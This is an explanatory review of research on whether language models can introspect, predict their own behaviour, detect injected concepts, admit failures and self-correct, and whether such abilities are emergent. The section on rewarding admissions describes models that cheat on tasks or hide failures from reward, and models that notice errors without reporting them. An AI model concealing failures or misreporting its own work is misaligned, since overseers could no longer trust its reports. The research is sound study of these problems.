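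Some of what models report about themselves seems to come from outside the model. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without instructions that named them. The models correctly identified their family but not their version or size. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own score on an index of general capability. These estimates barely changed even when the models could search the web and run code to test themselves. Variengien calls these quick results, and suggests that models may base their self-assessments largely on descriptions of earlier models in their training data.

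*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes a strict standard under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. When models reasoned about their own temperature setting, they could appear to introspect under a looser definition but failed this one. A model can guess that its temperature was high from the erratic text it wrote, but so can anyone else who reads that text.

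### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model that has studied the same behaviour, as it should if it has access to itself that others lack. They fine-tuned a model to predict features of the answers it would give, such as the second letter of a reply, without writing the answer first. They then trained a different model on the first model's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted that behaviour on new questions.

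Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time after training on Llama's behaviour. Llama's advantage disappeared for long outputs and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and training in self-prediction did not generalise to wider tests of self-knowledge.

A comment on the LessWrong post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* objects that a model would naturally predict its own outputs better than a separate model would, because asking what it would answer is close to asking the question again and involves similar processing. On this view, Llama may work out its answer internally and then report its second letter. GPT-4o cannot do this for Llama, but the ability only shows that a model can anticipate what it will write, not that it knows why it will write it.

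In another kind of test, models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models. The models may therefore have been using cues in the text, so their success is not evidence of privileged access to their internal states.

### Planting a concept in the activations

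An experimenter who changes a model's internal state knows what an accurate report of that state should contain. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test based on this in 2025. The procedure, described in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, has four steps.

1. Build a pattern for a concept. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents dust.
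2. Add the pattern during processing. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and asks whether it detects one. From just before that question until the end of the reply, the program replaces the activations *h* at one layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
3. Score the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.
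4. Repeat the test without an injection, to count false alarms.

The order matters in the third step because a strong enough injection makes a model write about the concept anyway, and the model could then infer the injection from the odd word in its own text. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought.

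Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and injection strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones produced confused or garbled text.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. Injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random patterns worked much less well, and the model detected only 9 in 100 even at a higher strength. To check whether the model was claiming detections just to get a chance to mention the concept, another prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

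The model did much worse when it had not been told about injections. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the injected concept.

"Emergent" in the paper's title refers to an ability that appears without explicit training for the task. Lindsey also suggests that introspection may emerge as models improve, because the two most capable models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. The evidence for this trend is thin, since success did not clearly follow capability among the other Claude models. Base models gave frequent false alarms, and their success rate never exceeded their false-alarm rate. Post-training therefore seems to matter a great deal, even if it did not target this task.

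### A year of replications

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across layers, as percentages.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9 | 1.3–13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7 | 0.7–12.9 | 0 of 50 |

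The detection rates exclude incoherent replies, which were common at some layers. Because there were so few control trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

Both models detected injections far more often than they could name the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas they should resemble the injected concept if the models could partly identify it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The correct names then come from the injection's ordinary effect of making the model write about the concept.

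Two further experiments support this separation. In one, the researchers replaced the model's earlier reply with the injected word before asking the question, so that it read "Bread" instead of "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. In the other, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Correct naming fell sharply, but detection did not depend on continuing the injection.

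Some of the detections may be false. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about its own injection, so a bias towards saying yes explains part of the effect at these settings but not all of it.

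Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) shows that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that concepts had been injected into its earlier context, although its middle layers contained signs of detection that weakened towards the final layers. Adding accurate information about how AI introspection works to the prompt raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information it recovered about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a maximum of 3.17 for nine equally likely concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have directly raised the probability of the concept without the model recognising the injection.

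Singh and colleagues question whether even successful detection is introspection. In their tests, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to the input text, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's results, but the two groups draw different conclusions. Lederman and Mahowald compare their finding to a theory of human introspection in which people notice that something has happened and then make up the details. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own processing, as distinct from the task, and consider the current evidence insufficient.

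Not every replication succeeded. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no cases that met Lindsey's strict criterion. Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model sometimes named injected concepts correctly, so the result may depend on the set-up and scoring. *Introspection or entropy?* compares how injections affect answers to the introspection question and to unrelated factual questions, and argues that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection.

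The broadest review so far is Shiller (2026), *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December. Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much explanations other than introspection could account for the results. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AI, whatever they can detect. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other explanations can account for much of the apparent self-access. Outsiders cannot run these experiments on the most promising models, which belong to the leading companies, so Shiller says it is up to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

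Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection in people too, and some consider it an elaborate illusion. Lederman was astonished that models could notice an injection at all, according to the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念* (2026). In IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, David Cox of IBM Research is less surprised, because monitoring internal processes could help a model with the tasks it trains on. He doubts that the ability deserves much philosophical weight as something emergent. Lindsey told Scientific American that a model describing its conscious experience is "more likely than not" making things up.

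Even on a favourable view, models cannot report most of their computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, describes a limited set of representations that a model can put into words, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

### Training models to describe their own processing

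Researchers have also trained models to give better self-reports. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, for instance between flats, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. Although the training showed them only choices, the models could report the weights they had learned when asked how much each feature mattered. Further training on such reports made the reports more accurate, including for other decisions.

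Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from what people usually want in a flat. This makes the result stronger evidence than an accurate report of an ordinary preference would be. A model could still work out its weights by simulating several choices and checking which option it would pick, much as Llama may have predicted its own answers.

Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations, for example by describing which parts of the input influenced an answer. They used existing methods of analysing networks to produce the correct explanations for training. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than a different model learned to explain them.

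Training on explanations could also teach a model to imitate the style of an explanation without checking itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often matched the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were supposed to describe. Copying is a poor explanation for this result, which occurred only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour.

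### Rewarding the admission of failure

Users may care more about whether a model failed, and whether it will admit it, than about its decision weights. Reinforcement learning can discourage such admissions if a response that hides a failure sometimes earns a higher score. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to remove this incentive with "confessions". After its answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task is not penalized for admitting it. They found that a version of GPT-5 often confessed to faults that its answer had hidden, and that training improved this modestly.

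The method still depends on how well the training process can judge honesty. If the judge misses a failure, a false claim of success may earn as much reward as a confession. Even a sincere confession can only include failures the model recognises.

When training doesn't explicitly reward models for admitting failures, how often they admit them can change unpredictably. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started most of their experiments from models that already reported many of their failures. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated the training many times. The task was Countdown, the number game from the experiments on reflection. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the repeated runs, in per cent.

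| Model | Runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 37.5–49.2 | 7.2–90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34.0–49.0 | 25.7–90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 30.2–61.9 | 5.6–62.8 |

The 32B model had no special training in reporting failures and was prompted to do so instead. Its figures come from a conservative automatic detector, and a blind reading of the outputs gave a range of 17% to 100%.

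On average, the training reduced admissions only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% across the 20 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate. A developer cannot tell from the share of problems solved whether a run has produced a model with a high or low admission rate. Tiny numerical differences were enough to change the outcome: when Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up each batch of calculations, admissions ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%.

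Whether a model admits a failure may also depend more on habit than on evidence that it failed. In the main set-up, the researchers inserted the paragraph break that usually came before a report in the training examples, and admissions became more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong did not make them more consistent. Therefore, when a model does not report an error, nobody can tell whether it missed the error or noticed it without reporting it.

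Feng and colleagues saw the same instability in a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", when training gave no rule for using it. Its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. With an explicit rule about when to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed it perfectly by the end of training. This suggests that directly rewarding honest reports, as in confessions, could make admissions more stable, but the researchers did not test that. They instead penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. Admissions then varied much less between runs, but the 1.5B models solved fewer problems.

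### Which reports could help with self-correction

A self-report can guide revision only if it helps separate wrong answers from right ones. Self-prediction does not, because a model can predict its own answer without being able to tell whether that answer is correct. Reports of learned decision weights do not either, although a user who saw them might object to how the model was making a choice. Researchers have tested whether both kinds of report are accurate, but not whether they help with revision, and the same is true of the main concept-injection experiment.

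In another experiment, which comes closer to error detection, Lindsey forced an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the model seems to use its earlier activations to determine whether a word was its own.

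This could help a model reject text that someone else inserted, or perhaps a poor word picked by random sampling. It would help little with ordinary mistakes, because when a model misreads a question, the wrong answer is the one it was already set to produce.

A model's reports of its own failures are the most directly useful of these reports, because a program could use them to decide which answers to retry. Suppose two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs each solve 40 of 100 problems. A model that reports 25.7% of its failures would flag about 15 of its 60 wrong answers, while one that reports 90.3% would flag about 54. The benefit would also depend on how often the model reports failure after a correct answer and whether it does better on a retry. Feng and colleagues treated disclosure and self-correction as separate abilities and measured only disclosure, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's training rewarded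 both.

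## Whether these abilities are emergent

Researchers have called self-correction, reflection and introspection emergent, but not always in the same sense. The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As scale increases, performance stays near the level of guessing and then rises well above it. Scale means the computation used in training or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion.

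Wei and colleagues also call a prompting or training technique emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough. This definition suits critique-and-revise loops, which can lower accuracy in one model and raise it in another.

### Three claims that share a word

Someone who calls an ability emergent may be making any of these claims:

- **Abruptness.** The ability appears suddenly as models get larger.
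- **Unpredictability.** Nobody could have foreseen it by extrapolating from smaller models.
- **No direct training.** Developers did not train the model for it. Wei and colleagues mention this sense too, noting that pretraining did not explicitly include the tasks. It is also the sense in which Lindsey called the detection of injected concepts emergent.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An ability that nobody trained for may still improve steadily and predictably as models get larger. An ability can also appear only above a certain size even when models are trained on it directly. For example, fine-tuning models to write out the steps of eight-digit addition helped only those with at least 40 million parameters.

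Wei and colleagues list two emergent abilities that are close to self-critique and self-explanation. In the first, from Kadavath and colleagues, asking a model whether its answer was true gave better-calibrated confidence than the standard method only at 52 billion parameters. In the second, models benefited from explanations in the prompt once they reached 280 billion parameters. This second result shows that a model can use explanations, but gives little evidence about whether it can explain itself.

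### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) was the first detailed study of critique and model size. The researchers fine-tuned five models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise such summaries and improve them. In one example, a critique pointed out that a story was set in a video game, not in a medieval kingdom as the summary said. Because the models had different pretraining data, the researchers ranked them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size.

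People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. Even so, the stronger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often, including when the researchers counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, reviewers found it 45% of the time with the best model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

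Revision looked more emergent, since the larger models improved their summaries while the smaller ones gained little or nothing. But revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only when the program picked the best of several critiques, and picking the best of eight revisions made without a critique may have worked even better.

Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason" to think the improvement in critiques was a fundamental trend. The improvement was less consistent on their artificial tasks, such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and they did not know whether it would persist after reinforcement learning. The training data also contained more critiques of larger models' summaries, though they thought this had little effect.

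They also compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's own score for whether a summary had flaws, and the other used people's ratings of how severe the flaws named in the model's critiques were. The model's score worked better, by about the same margin at every model size. Larger models therefore wrote better critiques but still did not describe every flaw they could detect. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the critiques worked better than the score.

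### Moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) report a specific threshold in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested eight Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Each model answered a question in three ways: with no further guidance, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus written reasoning about how to follow it.

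One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A score of 0 means no overall lean towards stereotypes, and 1 means that every definite answer follows one. Without guidance, models below 22 billion parameters scored about 0, and scores rose to about 0.20 in larger models. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction alone cut the score by about 43%, and the instruction and reasoning together cut it by 84%.

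The smaller models had almost no measured bias to remove, so this test could not show whether they were able to correct bias. They may have scored 0 only because they guessed at random, which would favour neither the grandson nor the grandfather.

Another test avoids this problem. Models filled in a pronoun in sentences about nurses, electricians and other workers. Without an instruction to avoid bias, their choices correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job, whatever the model's size. The instruction lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. In a third test, about admitting students to a law course, the instruction began to make a difference at 52 billion parameters. Without it, the 52-billion-parameter model was about 15 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student than an otherwise identical white one, and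 with it, about 5 points more likely.

These experiments tested a different ability from what most of the literature calls self-correction. The model received the instruction before it answered and never reviewed its answer. The 22-billion-parameter threshold is therefore evidence about following an instruction to be fair. Ganguli and colleagues attribute it to larger models being better at following instructions and at learning concepts such as discrimination.

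The threshold also depends on training. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) used the same kinds of prompt on models from 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, benefited from the instruction and outperformed every Llama-2 model, including the 70-billion-parameter one, on the questions about stereotypes. They credit Phi-3's safety training. They call 3.8 billion the new threshold, but the smaller models they tested were GPT-2 and OLMo, which differ from Phi-3 in much more than size.

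Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better on every task when it explained how to avoid a stereotype before answering. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with the plain instruction. This is one of the few comparisons of self-explanation across model sizes, but it measures whether the explanation improved the answer, not whether the explanation was faithful.

*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) questions whether successful correction shows any moral judgement. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about age stereotypes, an instruction to avoid bias raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 58.6% to 87.0%. But in four of the six kinds of bias tested, including the earlier correction in the prompt made the model worse at naming the stereotyped group. The model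 also reduced the toxicity of its responses more often than it correctly picked the less toxic of two of them.

Liu and colleagues use "innate" to mean that a model is sensitive to what makes a response wrong, so their conclusion is not directly about model size. The toxicity comparison is also weak. Mistral's average toxicity score was only 0.053 before correction and 0.043 after an instruction, so the two responses in many pairs may have been almost equally harmless. The results on stereotypes are better evidence that a model can follow a rule without being able to identify what the rule was meant to prevent.

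### Judging answers right or wrong

Eric Jang suggested in March 2023 that self-critique might be emergent. Jang asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude for a poem that did not rhyme, and all three wrote one that did. When asked whether the poem met the assignment, only GPT-4 identified the problem, and it then wrote a better poem. GPT-4 also identified that it had multiplied two five-digit numbers incorrectly, but its second answer was also wrong. These were a few hand-picked exchanges, and the models differed in training as well as scale, as Jang acknowledged.

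Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested the suggestion systematically in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. Google's PaLM-2 models, in five sizes, wrote 780,000 answers to questions from GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The researchers kept about 3,000 answers, a mix of right ones and convincing wrong ones, and favoured questions that the models answered inconsistently. The PaLM-2 models, ChatGPT and two generations of Meta's Llama models then analysed each answer and judged whether it was correct, a task on which guessing would score about 50%.

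Every medium-sized or smaller model scored close to chance on the mathematics and misconception questions. Among the models without instruction training, only PaLM-2-L, the largest in its family, did clearly better. Even PaLM-2-L reached only 54.14% on programs. When the PaLM-2 models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on mathematics, but all sizes were near chance on misconceptions. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch a calculation error by checking its answer again, but that a false belief distorts its critique as well as its answer.

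One study concludes that critique is emergent, but its evidence for a sudden jump in ability is thin. That evidence comes from one model, PaLM-2, whose sizes Google identified only by labels such as S and L. The study's benchmark also used borderline questions, which made it harder for weaker models to score above chance. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, models rejected obviously bad answers much more easily than plausible ones, so an easier benchmark might put the threshold at a smaller size.

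Luo and colleagues also use critique in a method called self-check. It starts with self-consistency, which samples 64 answers to a question and takes a vote. If the vote is close, the model judges each answer, and the program removes those judged wrong before voting again. The judging can work well. In one problem, a pack of four razors costs $4, each pack bought comes with another free, and a customer with a $2 coupon takes two packs. PaLM-2-L overlooked the free pack and answered 75 cents per razor, but its critique identified the mistake and gave the right price, 25 cents. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent.

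| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 | Vote after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM-2 | 80.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 96.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the vote. Self-check added 0.4 to 1.4 points, but it used extra model calls to judge the answers. The plain vote did not have those extra calls, so the comparison does not show that judging was the best use of them.

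### How a score can create a jump

The main objection to claims of abrupt emergence is that the jump may come from the way researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), begin with a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*. If the answer has *L* tokens and counts only when all of them are right, and if the errors are independent, then

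$$P(\text{answer correct}) = p^{L}.$$

The same reasoning applies to a problem with ten steps. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The first 30-point gain in per-step accuracy adds 11 points to the final score, and the next 15-point gain adds 49. On a test of 200 problems, the weakest model would probably score zero and appear to lack the ability.

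Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger, but when they measured how far each answer was from the right one, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which many of the claims relied, over 92% of the reported cases of emergence came from two measures: exact match, and whether the right option had the highest probability.

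Wei and colleagues noted that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but considered this an incomplete explanation of the jumps because they also occur on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that choosing a single option also imposes a threshold. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave to each option, the jumps disappeared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. If a hidden score *z* rises gradually and a test records only whether *z* exceeds some cut-off, the recorded result can go from 0 to 1 at once.

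### What the objection means for critique and revision

A verdict on a whole answer is one choice, so the verdict itself doesn't require multiplying probabilities over many tokens, but the cut-off still matters. Suppose three models of increasing size assign probabilities of 40%, 48% and 56% to the verdict "incorrect" for a flawed answer. If each model writes its more probable verdict, the first two approve the answer and the third rejects it, although the probability rose by the same 8 points each time. Over a whole benchmark, the change will be sudden only if the probabilities for many answers cross 50% at about the same model size, which could happen if smaller models tend to approve almost everything.

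Luo and colleagues had models analyse an answer step by step before giving a verdict, and one mistake in the analysis could make the verdict wrong. The chance of a correct verdict can therefore depend on the chances of getting each step right, multiplied together, so steady improvement in the steps could look like a sudden jump in the verdicts. The study scored only the verdicts, so its results can't show whether the underlying ability jumped or grew steadily with model size. The probabilities of the two verdicts at each size would help to settle this.

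Revision also has a threshold, at the point where it stops lowering accuracy. In a hypothetical family of five models that all start at 60% accuracy, the recovery rate rises evenly from 10% in the smallest model to 30% in the largest, while the harm rate falls evenly from 20% to 5%.

| Model | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10.0 | 20.0 | −8.0 |
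| 2 | 15.0 | 16.25 | −3.75 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 12.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 8.75 | +4.75 |
| 5 (largest) | 30.0 | 5.0 | +9.0 |

Self-correction goes from lowering the score by 8 points to raising it by 9. A researcher who tested only the first and last models might report that it had emerged, and by the definition that Wei and colleagues use for techniques, it would have. But the effect improves by the same 4.25 points from each model to the next, so anyone who measured the first two could have predicted that self-correction would make almost no difference to the third model's score.

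The point at which revision starts to help may still matter to users, who can benefit from it in larger models but not in smaller ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but grows smoothly under a finer one. The pass-or-fail result may be the relevant one for choosing a model, while the finer measure is more useful for forecasting.

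### Thresholds that remain

Some jumps in performance remain when the measure is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, including GSM8K and the exam questions of MMLU, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

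For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues still found the turning point when they measured the probability of the right option. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, and it can improve without any new knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random with full confidence has an average error of 1.5, but it could lower that to 0.75 by giving each option 25%.

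On this account, an ability depends on how well a model has learned to predict text, and making the model larger is only one way to improve its predictions. A smaller model trained on more data might cross the same threshold. But none of the 12 benchmarks tests critique. GSM8K is still relevant because a model that can't solve its math problems will struggle to check solutions to them, so a threshold in self-critique could partly result from one in mathematical ability.

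Other recent work also finds real discontinuities, though mostly in small or artificial settings:

- *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers from different random starting points. Their results on problems of unfamiliar length fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, so chance may help decide whether a particular model acquires the ability.
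- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of vocabulary and output changed abruptly at the same time during training.

These results refute the strongest version of the objection, that every jump in performance comes from the scoring method. They do not show such a jump for critique or revision. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still gives Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence alongside Schaeffer and colleagues' objection.

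### Examples, instructions and training text

An apparently new ability may also be a combination of familiar ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). In-context learning could explain part of the early results on critique, because Self-Refine's prompts contained sample feedback, and Luo and colleagues gave their models sample judgements. It can't explain everything, because RCI needed only a one-line request to find problems.

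Instruction training is another likely cause. A model trained only to continue text may not treat "find problems with your answer" as a request. In the tests by Ganguli and colleagues, more RLHF lowered the stereotype score, most strongly in the largest model. Wei and colleagues report that instruction training at first seemed to work only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, until other researchers obtained similar behaviour with 11 billion. Better training can therefore produce an ability in a smaller model, as it seems to have done for Phi-3.

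Models have also read many examples of people correcting themselves and each other. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the training text contained both prejudice and, perhaps less often, people identifying and correcting it, so a model could learn to do both. Open models' use of the word "wait" supports this explanation for reflection, because they mostly learned it from examples before reinforcement learning made it more common. Neither point shows how many such examples a model needs. To find out, researchers would have to remove critiques and corrections from the pretraining data and train otherwise identical models.

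### Does the evidence support each claim?

The evidence that critique appears abruptly as models grow is weak. Luo and colleagues found one model clearly above chance, but Saunders and colleagues saw a more gradual improvement over five models, and in SCRIT the score for locating errors rose across all three sizes tested. For revision, there is better evidence that a technique can be useless in small models and useful in large ones, but the change could still be gradual. A larger model may also gain less from revision because its remaining errors are harder, as in the accuracy-correction paradox. For explanation, there is almost no evidence of a jump. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended less on the written reasoning in the larger of two models, and in Young's hint tests the model's family and training mattered more than its size.

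None of these studies tested unpredictability by fitting a curve to smaller models, forecasting how well a larger one would critique, revise or explain, and comparing the forecast with the result. Even a failed forecast would not prove that the ability was impossible to predict. Critique and revision may be fairly predictable if researchers track verdict probabilities, recovery rates and harm rates instead of net gain. No comparable series of measurements exists for explanations, so whether that ability is unpredictable remains untested.

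The claim that these abilities appear without direct training has the most support, though in a limited form. Saunders and colleagues found that InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions in general, wrote surprisingly helpful critiques of summaries without training on that task, although their fine-tuned model did better and people did better still. The fine-tuned models provide no evidence about revision because they were trained on it directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment" is closer to evidence, since its rewards covered only the answer and the format, but its base model already showed reflection before that training began. Many later models were trained on corrections or rewarded for them, so their skill at revising cannot support the claim.

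A model can write a convincing explanation without access to its own processing, because its training text is full of explanations. Accurate reports are more surprising. The best example is the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, where models trained only on choices could report the random weights behind those choices. This is good evidence that a model can report accurately on itself without being trained to do so, at least for one simple kind of fact. Nobody has shown the same for the reasons a model gives when it explains an ordinary mistake.
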